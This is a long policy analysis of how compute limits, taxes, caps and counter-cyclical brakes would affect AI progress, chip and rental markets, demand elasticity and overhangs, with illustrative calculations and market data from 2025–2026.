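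This result follows largely from the assumption that experiments are the only input to research. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as an input, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45%. But they assume that staff grows only 1.6-fold a year. If AI agents made research labour grow tenfold a year while compute grew fivefold, the same formula would give a slowdown of about 30%. This calculation is illustrative and ignores the compute that the agents use. At present, the most defensible estimate is probably that progress would run at 55% to 70% of its former speed, depending on how fast research labour grew.

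One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. Under that forecast, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2033, instead of by 2029 as the trend suggests. It would reach 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

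Recent measurements don't fit well with time horizons growing in strict proportion to compute. By METR's January 2026 figures, time horizons have doubled about 2.2 times as often since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. Under strict proportionality, compute would also have had to double about 2.2 times as often, which would turn growth of fivefold a year into about 34-fold. The world's stock of AI chips has grown only about 3.3-fold a year. Leading developers may have increased their research compute faster than that, but better training methods probably explain much of the acceleration.

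### If AI takes over the research

A compute limit would lose much of its force if AI could speed up its own development without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how close this is. The condition for progress to accelerate on its own is

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by more than 15%.

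They estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% for each of the 16 index points gained since early 2025. They think even this is very likely too high, so AI progress probably still depends on growing inputs.

The margin may be smaller than it looks, though. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates of the return to research in three subfields of AI, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. By a rough calculation, a return of 1.9 would lower the threshold from 15% to about 8%, just below the reported gain. The same paper finds mixed evidence on whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier models grow. If they do, AI probably can't speed up its own development without limit on a fixed stock of chips.

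A surge could also end by itself. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts one of them to 5 units. The total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the total would still be 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which AI quickly improves what is easy to test and then stalls on the rest. A counter-cyclical rule might tighten the limit just as such a spurt was ending.

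### What export controls did to Chinese developers

American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, are the closest thing to a real test of a compute limit. The results are hard to interpret because Chinese developers have also smuggled chips and learned from American models.

AI Futures Project estimates that China is about four to eight months behind the US in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting less compute for about ten years while the country catches up. China would hope to use smuggling and stolen technology to keep its models one or two years behind instead of four or five. This is a blogger's interpretation, but it suggests that the chip shortage alone would put China much further behind than it actually is.

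Anthropic also emphasises copying in a policy essay about AI leadership in 2028. It predicts Chinese companies could catch up or even take the lead unless the United States closes loopholes in its controls and stops them from training on American models' answers. Anthropic competes with those companies, and its scenarios are forecasts.

A large shortage of chips can produce a fairly small lag. At the thirtyfold growth in the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of the compute but equally good algorithms would be only about eight months behind. It can stay that close as long as others keep discovering algorithms it can copy. If every country adopted the same limit, there would be no unrestricted leader to copy, so the limit would probably slow progress more than export controls have slowed China.

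### What a 70/25/5 split would do

AI Futures Project modelled its proposal to give 70% of compute to outside customers, 25% to published safety research and 5% to making models more capable. In the model, the limit begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. The group assumes that the safety research also advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on them would, which makes the split equivalent to a 90% minimum for customers.

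The group presents the results, based on two members' assumptions about AI progress, only as charts and states no length of delay in the text. A rough estimate is still possible. If a company used 40% of its compute for capability research before the limit and the equivalent of 10% afterwards, that research would have a quarter as much compute. With total compute growing fivefold a year, it would need

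ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86 years, or about ten months,

to get back to its former amount. A constant share thus causes a delay, much like a one-off tax, and doesn't permanently slow the growth of compute.

This illustrative estimate could be too low if AI does most of the research. The company would then have weaker models doing that research and less compute to run them on, which would slow work on their successors. AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, because China would no longer be catching up.

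### Why progress can snap back

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which attributes such savings to better chips and algorithms. A limit on AI doesn't stop these savings, but it prevents developers from using them to build more capable models. This creates an overhang, the gap between the models developers are allowed to build and those they could build.

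When the limit ends, developers can use the accumulated improvements together, so progress is faster for a while than it would have been without the limit. felipecalerof calls this snapping back and expects it to recover only part of the lost time.

This explains why a short pause may not help. Suppose the government pauses training for six months, and developers later make up four of those months by working at double speed. Suppose also that the critical window, when preparation is most useful, covers twelve months of normal progress. If it opens just as the pause ends, developers get through eight months' worth of progress in the first four months and the rest in another four. The window lasts eight months instead of twelve, so the pause has made things worse. If the window opens more than four months after the pause, it lasts the usual twelve. (The figures are illustrative.)

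The type of limit determines what adds to the overhang. A cap on single training runs leaves companies free to keep experimenting, so both algorithms and chips contribute. A limit on research compute slows algorithmic progress, but companies still have plenty of chips that they could quickly move from serving customers to research. AI Futures Project compares compute kept out of capability research to "dry tinder". It worries about this most under long international agreements and has proposed that countries be able to destroy each other's compute if one breaks the agreement. A data-centre moratorium leaves fewer installed chips to redirect, and new sites take time to build, so its overhang should take longer to use up.

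An overhang also makes the limit harder to enforce while it lasts. As the cost of reaching the permitted maximum falls, more companies and countries can exceed it, and they have more to gain from doing so.

A long limit could slow the growth of the overhang it creates. Producing more chips helps chipmakers learn and spreads their costs. felipecalerof expects hardware to improve more slowly if a limit reduces demand for several years. If the compute a dollar buys normally doubled every two years, it would be 5.7 times as high after five years. With an assumed slower doubling time of four years, it would be only 2.4 times as high. Hardware progress would slow only if the limit reduced total demand for chips, but customers may use whatever compute researchers give up.

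### Loosening the limit in a slump

Officials would loosen a counter-cyclical brake only after a boom ended, and by then the brake may have been holding back progress for years. The overhang could therefore be close to its peak when they loosen the limit.

A simple formula shows when this is dangerous:

pace after release = *p* + *s* × (*b* − *a*) × *T* / *r*

Here *b* is the pace the boom would have reached without a brake, *a* is the pace the brake allowed, and *T* is the length of the boom in years. A share *s* of the lost progress builds up as overhang, which developers use up over *r* years, and *p* is the pace the slump would have had anyway.

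Suppose the brake holds a boom of 30 index points a year to 15, and the slump would bring 5. These illustrative figures give three quite different results:

| Case | Length of boom | Share that builds up | Time to use it up | Pace after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small overhang | 1 year | Half | 1 year | 12.5 points a year |
| Large overhang, sudden release | 2 years | All | 1 year | 35 points a year |
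| Large overhang, gradual release | 2 years | All | 3 years | 15 points a year |

The overhang is likely to be small if the boom was short and the limit slowed experiments as well as training runs. A slump that began because researchers had run out of good ideas also helps keep it small. Loosening the limit then speeds up progress in a slow year without causing a new surge, as supporters of a counter-cyclical limit would hope.

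The overhang is likely to be large if the boom was long and companies kept experimenting under a cap on training runs. The release would be fastest if the slump was financial, with customers leaving and chips sitting idle, because developers could use those chips immediately. Progress after the release would then be faster than it would have been during the boom without the limit.

Officials might also loosen the limit because the limit itself had slowed progress, even while the boom continued and the overhang kept growing. The same problem can arise with a tax tied to an index.

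Officials could avoid this by estimating the overhang as well as the pace of progress. Auditors could ask how much compute a company's latest methods would need to reproduce last year's best model, and how much compute the company could move into training within a month. If the methods needed a sixth as much compute and the company could use five times as much in its next training run, that run could have thirty times the effective compute of last year's. Officials would then have good reason to loosen the limit in small steps, even in a deep slump.

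## Whether a brake raises or lowers demand for compute

A brake slows AI only if companies use less compute than they would have without it. That isn't guaranteed, because companies react to a brake they expect and can find other uses for chips that a rule keeps out of research.

### Use, spending and demand

It is easy to confuse the compute that companies use, the money they spend on it, and their demand, which is how much they would buy at a given price. Suppose customers buy 100 units at $1 each. A tax raises the price to $1.20, and they buy 90. Use has fallen by 10%, but spending has risen from $100 to $108. Demand hasn't changed, because they would buy 100 units again if the price went back to $1. If they instead hear that a limit is coming and want 130 units at $1 while they can still get them, demand has risen. (These numbers are illustrative.)

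Better software complicates this by getting more tokens out of the same chips. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption soared after the Watt steam engine reduced the coal needed for a task (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). The same could happen with compute. If developers halve the compute behind each token and pass on the saving, total compute use rises only if customers buy more than twice as many tokens, which requires a price elasticity above 1. At an elasticity of 0.78, customers would buy 72% more tokens and compute use would fall by 14%. At 1.1, they would buy 114% more and compute use would rise by 7%.

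A limit on research delays improvements that reduce the compute needed per token. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% on 30 July 2026, and it credits its GPT-5.6 Sol model with finding ways to run its models more efficiently. Without such improvements, customers would use fewer tokens, but total compute use would be higher than it is now if the elasticity of demand is below 1.

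### How AI customers respond to prices

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of competing models. Estimates of elasticity range from almost zero to above 1, mainly because they compare different things.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use. The trend line for models' use against their cost was nearly flat. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. But expensive models tend to be better. If an excellent model at $10 and a mediocre one at $1 sell equally well, the line is flat, even though customers might abandon the excellent one if its price doubled. Aubakirova and colleagues call demand inelastic, but they don't claim to have analysed cause and effect.

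*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids differences in quality by comparing companies that sell the same open-source model. Its estimate of the price elasticity of demand is 0.55 before adjusting for which model each company sells and 1.08 after. The estimate is 1.11 when it compares prices within the same model and day and allows for lasting differences between sellers.

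This figure is too high to use for a tax that everyone pays. A customer who switches to a cheaper seller of the same model still uses about as much compute. If every seller raised its price, customers would have no cheaper seller to switch to, so Demirer and colleagues expect the whole market to respond much less. Some of the switching is also automatic, because OpenRouter's software can choose the seller for the customer, partly by price.

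*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk 2026), a student paper from New York University, estimates an elasticity in between. The posted price of a single model rarely changes, so Lisk sorts each company's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and tracks the average price of each group. The elasticity is 0.78 if the whole market is twice the size of OpenRouter's and 1.10 if it is one and a half times the size, but the true size is unknown. A group's average price can also fall just because users move to a cheaper model within it, and Lisk's statistical corrections may not fully remove this effect.

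OpenRouter's users may also be unusual. YipitData, a data vendor, says they are probably price-sensitive and has seen them move to cheaper models much faster than other customers do.

### The discounts of summer 2026

A large price change gives a more direct test. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenAI discounted two new models, Terra and Luna, on OpenRouter. OpenAI also cut its own prices on 30 July, and the combined reductions made Terra about 60% cheaper and Luna about 90% cheaper. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, which had no discount at the time, rose only 1.1-fold.

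Adjusting for Sol's growth gives elasticities of about 1.8 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. These estimates are rough because the discounts were smaller in the first three days. Customers' total spending roughly doubled for Terra and grew by about 40% for Luna.

However, the two models took about three quarters of their gain in token share from other developers. A discount on all models could not draw customers from rivals in this way. Rivals' use still rose slightly, so the discounts may have created some new use. But OpenRouter was probably growing anyway. At the rate Lisk measured the previous winter, when weekly use tripled in half a year, the platform would have grown about 12% between the two periods.

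The days after the discount are even harder to interpret. Both models' prices doubled when the discount ended, yet their combined daily use was 38% higher than during the discount. OpenRouter said this was "mostly thanks to a few whales", and over six days a few large customers can outweigh everyone else's response.

| Evidence | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | About 0.06 |
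| Lisk | Groups of models from one company | 0.78 or 1.10 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Sellers of the same open-source model | 1.11 |
| OpenRouter, with the calculation above | Two models before and during a discount | 1.1 and 1.8 |

When prices rise across the whole market, the short-run elasticity of demand seems most likely to be below 1, but none of these sources measures it.

### Why use may respond more over several years

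Businesses need time to build AI into their work, so they may respond much more to a price that stays low. Rogelberg reports that the consultancy Bain found the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number consumed grew by 450%, or 5.5-fold. If the lower price caused all of this growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5.

The lower price almost certainly didn't cause all of the growth in use, because models also became more capable and agents now use more tokens for each request. If the price elasticity of demand were 1, the lower price would explain a doubling of use, and other causes would explain the remaining 2.75-fold growth.

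Rogelberg also reports that spending on language models doubled in about half a year, based on an index from the data company Silicon Data. This is doubtful because, as the trading firm Citadel Securities explains, the index measures the price and mix of the tokens customers buy, so it can rise when they choose more expensive models. The index had started to fall by June. Fortune (2026) reports that cheaper tokens have not led to a rush for the best models, and that buyers increasingly treat tokens as interchangeable.

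New models can also increase use without a price cut. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly took users from the previous Sonnet model, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to expand the market. So a rule that delays new models might sometimes just keep customers on an older model and at other times prevent additional use.

Some opponents of a token tax argue that it would raise prices and stop this growth in use. Irwin and colleagues would let prices fall and use grow first, and tax companies only after their profits pass a threshold. By then many businesses may depend on AI, so the same tax might reduce use less in the short run than it would have earlier.

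### What a 20% price rise would do

The range of estimates matters a great deal for a tax. Suppose a tax raises the price of AI by 20% for every customer, and demand doubles every year. These are illustrative calculations for three of the estimates:

| Elasticity | Immediate fall in use | Change in spending, including tax | Time until use is back at its old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1% | +19% | 6 days |
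| 0.78 | 13% | +4% | 2½ months |
| 1.1 | 18% | −2% | 3½ months |

In the last case, use would still be 18% lower than it would have been without the tax, even after it returned to its old level. If demand grew as fast as OpenRouter's did in Lisk's data, that return would take only about a month. Anyone who looked only at total use would see growth resume almost at once and might conclude that the tax had failed.

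These calculations assume that customers can buy as much as they want. The chief executives of Alphabet and Amazon both said in mid-2026 that they couldn't meet demand, according to Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*. Their companies benefit if people think so, but their spending plans suggest that the executives believe it themselves.

A shortage makes a tax much weaker at first. Suppose data centres can supply 100 units and customers want 120 at the current price. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 20% price rise reduces what they want to 98, so use falls by 2% instead of 18%. In a slump, when customers want only 90 units, the same price rise reduces use to 74, the full 18%. A fixed tax could therefore do very little in a boom and a lot in a slump. (This example assumes that sellers add the tax to the price and change nothing else.)

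felipecalerof makes a related point about overhangs. If customers are already waiting for compute, a brake that reduces demand might leave all of the available chips in use.

### Buying chips before a limit starts

Companies that expect a limit have a reason to act before it takes effect. In what he called the "green paradox", the economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that owners of oil and coal who expect strict climate rules later will sell more now, while they still can, so prices fall and emissions rise in the meantime.

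American export controls seem to have had a similar effect on chips. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia then sold a slower version there, the A800. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $1 billion of A800s for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024, partly because they feared new controls. The United States extended its controls to the A800 in October 2023.

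This is good evidence that companies try to buy early, but it doesn't show how much early buying added to demand. ChatGPT had appeared less than a year before, and the same companies needed chips for their own chatbots. The new controls also came before the 2024 deliveries, so much of the attempted stockpiling may have failed. Chinese orders for a later chip, the H20, jumped in early 2025, before the US began requiring licences for it that April. DeepSeek's models had just become very popular, which could also explain the jump.

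Buying early made sense because the controls applied to sales. A chip that was already in China went on working at full speed. A limit on how companies use their chips can have the opposite effect. Suppose a chip would earn $10,000 a year for four years, but a limit will halve its earnings from the second year. A buyer can expect $25,000 instead of $40,000, so a chip that costs $30,000 is no longer worth buying. (This example is illustrative and ignores interest.)

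### Training models before a limit starts

Under a limit on use, companies would be more likely to hurry their training, because computing time can't be stored but a trained model can be kept and used later.

Training early takes more compute, however, because algorithms keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, a company that trains a model six months early needs about 1.7 times as much compute for the same result. This will deter some companies. Those that go ahead will use more compute than they would have without the limit, and they will use it during the boom.

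The notice period largely determines how much training developers can fit in before a limit starts. With a year's notice, a developer can plan a training run, rent extra chips and finish in time. With two weeks' notice, it could complete a run that was nearly done but could hardly start a large new one.

A public index also gives companies notice, even if the law requires none. If the limit tightens when progress reaches 25 index points a year, and the latest figure is 22 and rising, companies have reason to train before it tightens. Officials could avoid this by keeping the trigger secret, but then companies couldn't plan and outsiders couldn't check whether officials had followed the rule. A tax that rises gradually with the index seems better, because companies would save little by training just before any one date.

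Expecting a limit can also help even out chip purchases over the cycle. If companies learn that every boom brings a tax on buying chips, they will buy more in slumps, when there is no tax. However, they would then enter the next boom with more chips than they would otherwise have had.

### Saving up permission to compute

A government could issue allowances for compute, as the European Union does for carbon dioxide. Companies in the EU's carbon market need an allowance for each tonne they emit, and they may save unused ones for later. They save more if they expect a tighter cap. Saving them raises demand for allowances, but it lowers emissions now and raises them later, which is the reverse of the timing when companies buy chips early.

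Since 2019 the EU has also auctioned fewer allowances when companies hold more than 833 million unused ones. It puts the withheld allowances in a reserve, and since 2023 it has cancelled those in the reserve above a certain amount. The total that companies may emit over the years therefore depends on how many unused allowances they keep.

In "An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox" (2021), Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl showed how this can backfire. Suppose governments announce that they will close coal plants in ten years. Companies then expect allowances to be worth less in the future, so they save fewer and emit more now. Because companies hold fewer unused allowances, the EU cancels fewer, and total emissions can rise. This result comes from an economic model, not observed emissions, but the mechanism follows directly from the EU's rules.

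The same thing could happen with compute. Suppose developers hold 40 unused units of allowance and the authority cancels a quarter of them, which is 10. The government then announces a data-centre moratorium that will start in three years. Saved allowances will be less useful once chips are scarce, so developers use 20 units now, and the authority cancels only 5 of the remaining 20. The announcement has increased the total compute that developers may use by 5 units. (The figures are illustrative, and the increase disappears if the moratorium leaves at least 5 of the allowances unused.)

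A counter-cyclical authority could also mistake the saving of allowances for a slump. If developers used only 80 of their 100 units because they expected a tighter cap, research would appear to be slowing. If the authority then loosened the cap, it would give developers extra allowances just when they were preparing to use the ones they had saved.

felipecalerof's yearly cap avoids this as long as unused compute doesn't carry over. But a developer with compute left in December would have a reason to run experiments of little value, especially if its next cap depended on how much it had used. Officials should therefore not base a company's cap on its recent use.

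### Whether a promise to loosen would enlarge the boom

Investors might see the promise of looser limits in a slump as a kind of insurance and build more during the boom.

Consider a data centre that costs $100 million, of which lenders provide $70 million. In this illustrative example, a boom and a slump are equally likely:

| Rule | Value in a boom | Value in a slump | Average | Lenders' loss in a slump |
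|---|---|---|---|---|
| No brake | $150 million | $60 million | $105 million | $10 million |
| Fixed limit | $120 million | $55 million | $87.5 million | $15 million |
| Counter-cyclical limit | $120 million | $75 million | $97.5 million | None |

The data centre is worth more in a slump under the counter-cyclical limit than with no brake because developers rent the chips that customers no longer want and use them for research they had to postpone in the boom. Without that postponed research, removing the limit in a slump would only bring the value back to $60 million, the same as with no brake, and the limit would give investors no insurance.

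Lenders would prefer the counter-cyclical limit and might charge lower interest. But the average value of the data centre falls below its cost, so its owners would be less willing to build it. The promise to loosen therefore probably increases investment compared with a fixed limit, but usually not compared with having no limit. The exception would be a boom in which fear of a slump had made loans very expensive.

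The promise could matter most to companies that have borrowed to build data centres before finding tenants. Fortune reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of their bonds vulnerable if token prices don't keep up.

No one has measured how such a brake affects demand for AI compute. Jiménez and colleagues' study of Spain offers weak evidence from banking. Banks that had to set aside more money lent less in the boom, even though they knew they could use that money in a downturn. This suggests that the rule's immediate cost outweighed any insurance effect for those banks, but they may have worried more about current profits than investors in data centres would.

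### When research chips start serving customers

A minimum share for external inference, such as the one AI Futures Project proposes, could lower the price of AI for customers. If a developer raises the share of its compute that serves customers from 60% to 70%, it can serve about 17% more requests. If all developers do the same, the price has to fall until customers want that many more requests.

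The price cut depends on the elasticity. At 1.1, a 13% cut is enough. At 0.78 it takes 18%. At 0.06, the price would have to fall by 92%, and developers would leave the chips idle long before that. (These are illustrative calculations.)

The summer discounts support the idea that lower token prices attract more use, but much of that use shifted from rivals. If every developer had spare capacity at once, the increase would be smaller. In a shortage like the one in 2026, the extra capacity could go to customers who were already waiting, with little reduction in price. In a slump, it would probably lead to much lower prices or idle chips.

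In the short run, total compute use would not rise, because the same chips would serve customers instead of researchers. But AI would spread faster through the economy, which is a drawback for someone worried about unemployment. Over several years, lower prices would make new chips less profitable and discourage purchases, unless the new customers increased their use so much that the developer earned more from them in total, which again requires an elasticity above 1. A tax on deployment could offset the price cut.

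### How design, notice and time change the result

A limit on use that starts with little notice should lower research compute from the start. A tax on chip purchases announced a year ahead would raise demand first, and the reduction that follows might not offset that increase until later.

Suppose developers buy 100 units of chips each quarter. The government announces that a 20% tax on chips will start in a year. Developers buy two quarters' worth early, then nothing for half a year, and after that 82 units a quarter (using an elasticity of 1.1 and assuming that suppliers can deliver the extra chips):

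| Period | Without the tax | With the tax | Running total with the tax, compared with no tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice year | 400 | 600 | 50% higher |
| First year of the tax | 400 | 164 | 4.5% lower |
| Second year of the tax | 400 | 328 | 9% lower |

The tax lowers total purchases within two years of the announcement. But 200 units arrive up to a year earlier than planned, so developers have more chips throughout the notice year and for some time after it.

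A counter-cyclical tax is more exposed to this problem than a permanent one. If a slump ends the tax after one year and developers go back to buying 100 units a quarter, they buy only 3% less over the three years than they would have without the tax, and 50% more in the boom year before it starts. If they know the tax will be short, they may also postpone purchases until it ends.

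## How chip, rental and data-centre markets would respond

Developers can stock up on chips before a tax only if someone has chips to sell, and supply was very tight in 2026. If suppliers can't quickly adjust how much compute they offer, a tax mostly reduces what they earn. A cap on use works at once, but it makes permission to use compute valuable.

### How long new supply takes

A data centre needs chips, memory, a building and electricity, and can't open until the last of these is ready. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, reports lead times of three to seven months in early 2026 for one line of Nvidia's GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. New chip and memory factories take years to build.

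The shortage goes well beyond chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes rising prices for memory, fibre-optic cable, data-centre space and gas turbines. Grid connections may be the hardest part to speed up. Shanghai Metals Market, a Chinese price-reporting company, warns in *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* that power grids can't expand as fast as computing capacity. The US Senate passed a bill on 19 November to shorten permitting for power plants and transmission lines, according to AP, but the House has yet to vote on it.

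Customers have responded by signing long contracts. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* reports a five-year offer in October at 132,000 yuan a month for a server with Nvidia's H200 chips. According to SMM, customers used to sign such contracts to protect themselves from price changes, but now want to make sure they get any chips at all. These commitments slow the market's response to a brake, because a customer who has promised five years of payments can't easily cut back when a tax takes effect.

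### What rental prices show

Many AI companies rent chips by the hour from cloud companies, including "neoclouds", which specialise in AI chips. Several data companies track the prices, including Silicon Data, whose figures appear in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, and Ornn, whose figures the investor Tunguz cites. Nvidia's H100 chip is older than its B200.

| Data | Chip | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
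|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | H100 | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| Silicon Data | H100 | Just under $2 (January 2026) | Nearly $3 (August 2026) |
| Silicon Data | B200 | Just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50–5.80 (August 2026) |
| Ornn | B200 | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (six weeks later) |

The SemiAnalysis rental price series is probably the best of these for a regulator because it follows one chip on one type of contract. It reached a low point in October 2025. All of the series show prices rising in 2026, which is unusual for old chips, since they normally get cheaper to rent as better ones appear.

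The price series agree much less about size and timing. Silicon Data priced the B200 at almost $5 in January, about twice Ornn's price in March. Ornn's prices for the H100 and B200 fell by about 23% in the first quarter, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), while SemiAnalysis was describing a rush to buy chips. A limit tied to Ornn's index might have loosened in March, while one tied to contract prices would have tightened.

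Even reports of the same data conflict. Two reports cite an October post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was based on Ornn's figures. The Russian report gives price rises since January of 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 160% and 35%. The Asianet article also says that prices were 9% to 143% above what they would be if chips lost value steadily over six years. The Russian report gives that same range for the rises since January, so one of the two probably misread the post.

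A regulator also couldn't tell from rental prices alone whether demand had boomed or supply was short. Rental prices might fall while AI companies used more compute than ever, if hundreds of new data centres opened, and a moratorium could raise prices while growth slowed. The regulator would therefore need to know how many chips are running as well as what they cost to rent.

Prices understate a shortage when buyers can't get chips at any quoted price. SemiAnalysis found that cloud companies had sold all their on-demand capacity. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that a customer in China offered 100,000 yuan a month in September for a server with eight H100s and found none available. That offer was about 15% above the highest price in SMM's index later that month. Fixed-price contracts also hide some of the rise in prices. World Journal notes that customers who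 signed one in the past two years now pay less than the market price, and their costs will probably rise when the contract ends.

### Whether compute futures would improve the signal

A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. A developer that expects to rent chips in a year can buy such a contract now, and if the rental price is then above the fixed price, the contract pays the difference. Officials could use the prices of these contracts to estimate how scarce traders expect compute to be.

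Compute futures began trading on 3 December 2026 on a small European venue, according to *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026), a press release from the company that runs the venue's technology. The futures cover four Nvidia chips and track the estimated US price of a one-year rental. Cyprus's securities regulator supervises the venue, and only professional members can trade there, according to the company's *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue*. It is too early to tell whether enough members will trade for the prices to be informative.

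American exchanges are still waiting for approval to launch futures on computing power. CME Group (2026), which runs large futures markets, planned to start on 5 October with contracts on the H100 and B200 chips. Each contract would cover the use of one chip for 730 hours, an average month, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, has extended its review to 8 January 2027. An unnamed source told the Financial Times that the commission wants the launch to succeed and won't be rushed by Wall Street (UDN's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*).

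The CFTC has good reasons to be careful about compute derivatives. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which companies negotiate most deals privately. Some indexes rely partly on cloud companies' advertised prices, so a company could move an index by changing its own price list. The document also cites an estimate that the world's AI compute provided between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion of services a year at the end of 2025. The upper figure is about three times the lower, so the size of the market is still uncertain.

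Chips are also hard to trade as a commodity. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) points out that Nvidia replaces its chips every 18 to 24 months and largely sets their price, because it has more than 80% of the market. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch* reports that two investors declined to back startups in this field partly because the shortage might not last.

A liquid futures market would create another problem for a limit tied to futures prices. Suppose, for illustration, that a limit on research tightens when the futures price for next year's rentals reaches $4. Traders expect the rental price to be $4.40 without the tighter limit and $3.60 with it. A futures price above $4 would then be too high, because the limit would tighten and rentals would fall to $3.60, while a price below $4 would be too low, because the limit would stay loose and rentals would reach $4.40. The futures price would tend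 to stay near $4, where traders think tightening is about as likely as not, and officials would learn little from it. Futures would be more useful as a check on other signals than as an automatic trigger. Tightening the limit gradually would also avoid the abrupt change in expected rental prices at $4.

Long leases already give a rough forecast of rental prices. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* compares a five-year offer at 84,000 yuan a month with a one-year offer at 87,000. If the first year of the longer lease is also worth 87,000 a month, the other four years average 83,250, only about 4% less. This ignores interest, and two offers from different regions are weak evidence. But they suggest that sellers in October expected an ageing chip to remain valuable for years.

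### Who pays a tax on compute

Tax incidence is the division of a tax between buyers and sellers. It depends on the price elasticity of demand, *d*, and on the elasticity of supply, *s*, which is the percentage by which sellers offer more when the price they receive rises by 1%. For a tax at rate *t*,

fall in use ≈ *t* × *s* × *d* / (*s* + *d*)

sellers' share of the tax = *d* / (*s* + *d*)

The side that can adjust less pays more. Sellers of compute can adjust very little at first, because a data centre with its chips installed earns more by running cheaply than by standing empty. After a few years they can adjust much more by building fewer data centres. For a 20% tax and a demand elasticity of 1, the formulas give these results:

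| Supply elasticity | Fall in use | Paid by sellers | Paid by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (existing data centres) | 2% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 67% | 33% |
| 2 (once building plans adjust) | 13% | 33% | 67% |

These calculations are illustrative, and the supply elasticities are assumed rather than measured. The formulas are approximations that work best for small taxes. If both elasticities stay constant as prices change, use falls by 1.6% in the first row and 11% in the last.

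The earlier estimate that a 100% tax would delay compute by about five months assumed that buyers pay the whole tax. With a supply elasticity of 0.1, the same tax reduces use by only 6%, which is a delay of about two weeks. Such a small effect would suit a tax meant to raise revenue, like Wyden's, but not one meant to slow AI.

A tax that starts in a boom may have most of its effect after the boom. Suppose the government introduces one in January 2027, and data centres take two years to build. Companies will mostly finish the sites they already paid for, so the tax reduces the number of new sites opening only from 2029. If the boom ends in 2028, the reduction arrives during the slump, perhaps after the government has lifted the tax.

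Promising to lift the tax when the boom ends also weakens its effect on building. Investors who expect it to be lifted may hardly change their plans, since a data centre they start today may not open until the tax is gone. If they expect to pay a 20% tax in half of the years that the data centre operates, they will treat it roughly like a permanent tax of 10%. With a supply elasticity of 2, that reduces use by about 7%, compared with 13% for a permanent 20% tax.

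### What a cap does, and who profits from it

A cap on use can raise prices before anyone changes a building plan. Suppose companies use 100 units of compute an hour at $3 each, and running the chips costs their owners $0.50 per unit. If the government caps use at 90 units and the demand elasticity is 1, customers will pay about $3.33 per unit.

But ten units' worth of chips are idle, and their owners would rather rent them out for a little more than $0.50 than earn nothing. This competition pushes the price of a chip without permission to use it down towards $0.50. The permission itself is then worth the remaining $2.83. Economists call this a scarcity rent, and for 90 units it comes to about $255 an hour. To achieve the same reduction with a tax, the government would have to charge the whole $2.83, more than five times what the owner keeps. (The figures are illustrative.)

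The way the government distributes permits determines who gets this money:

| Permits | Who collects the scarcity rent |
|---|---|
| Free to AI developers | The developers |
| Free to data-centre owners | The owners |
| Auctioned | The government, if bidders compete |
| Free and tradable | Whoever receives them first, by using or selling them |

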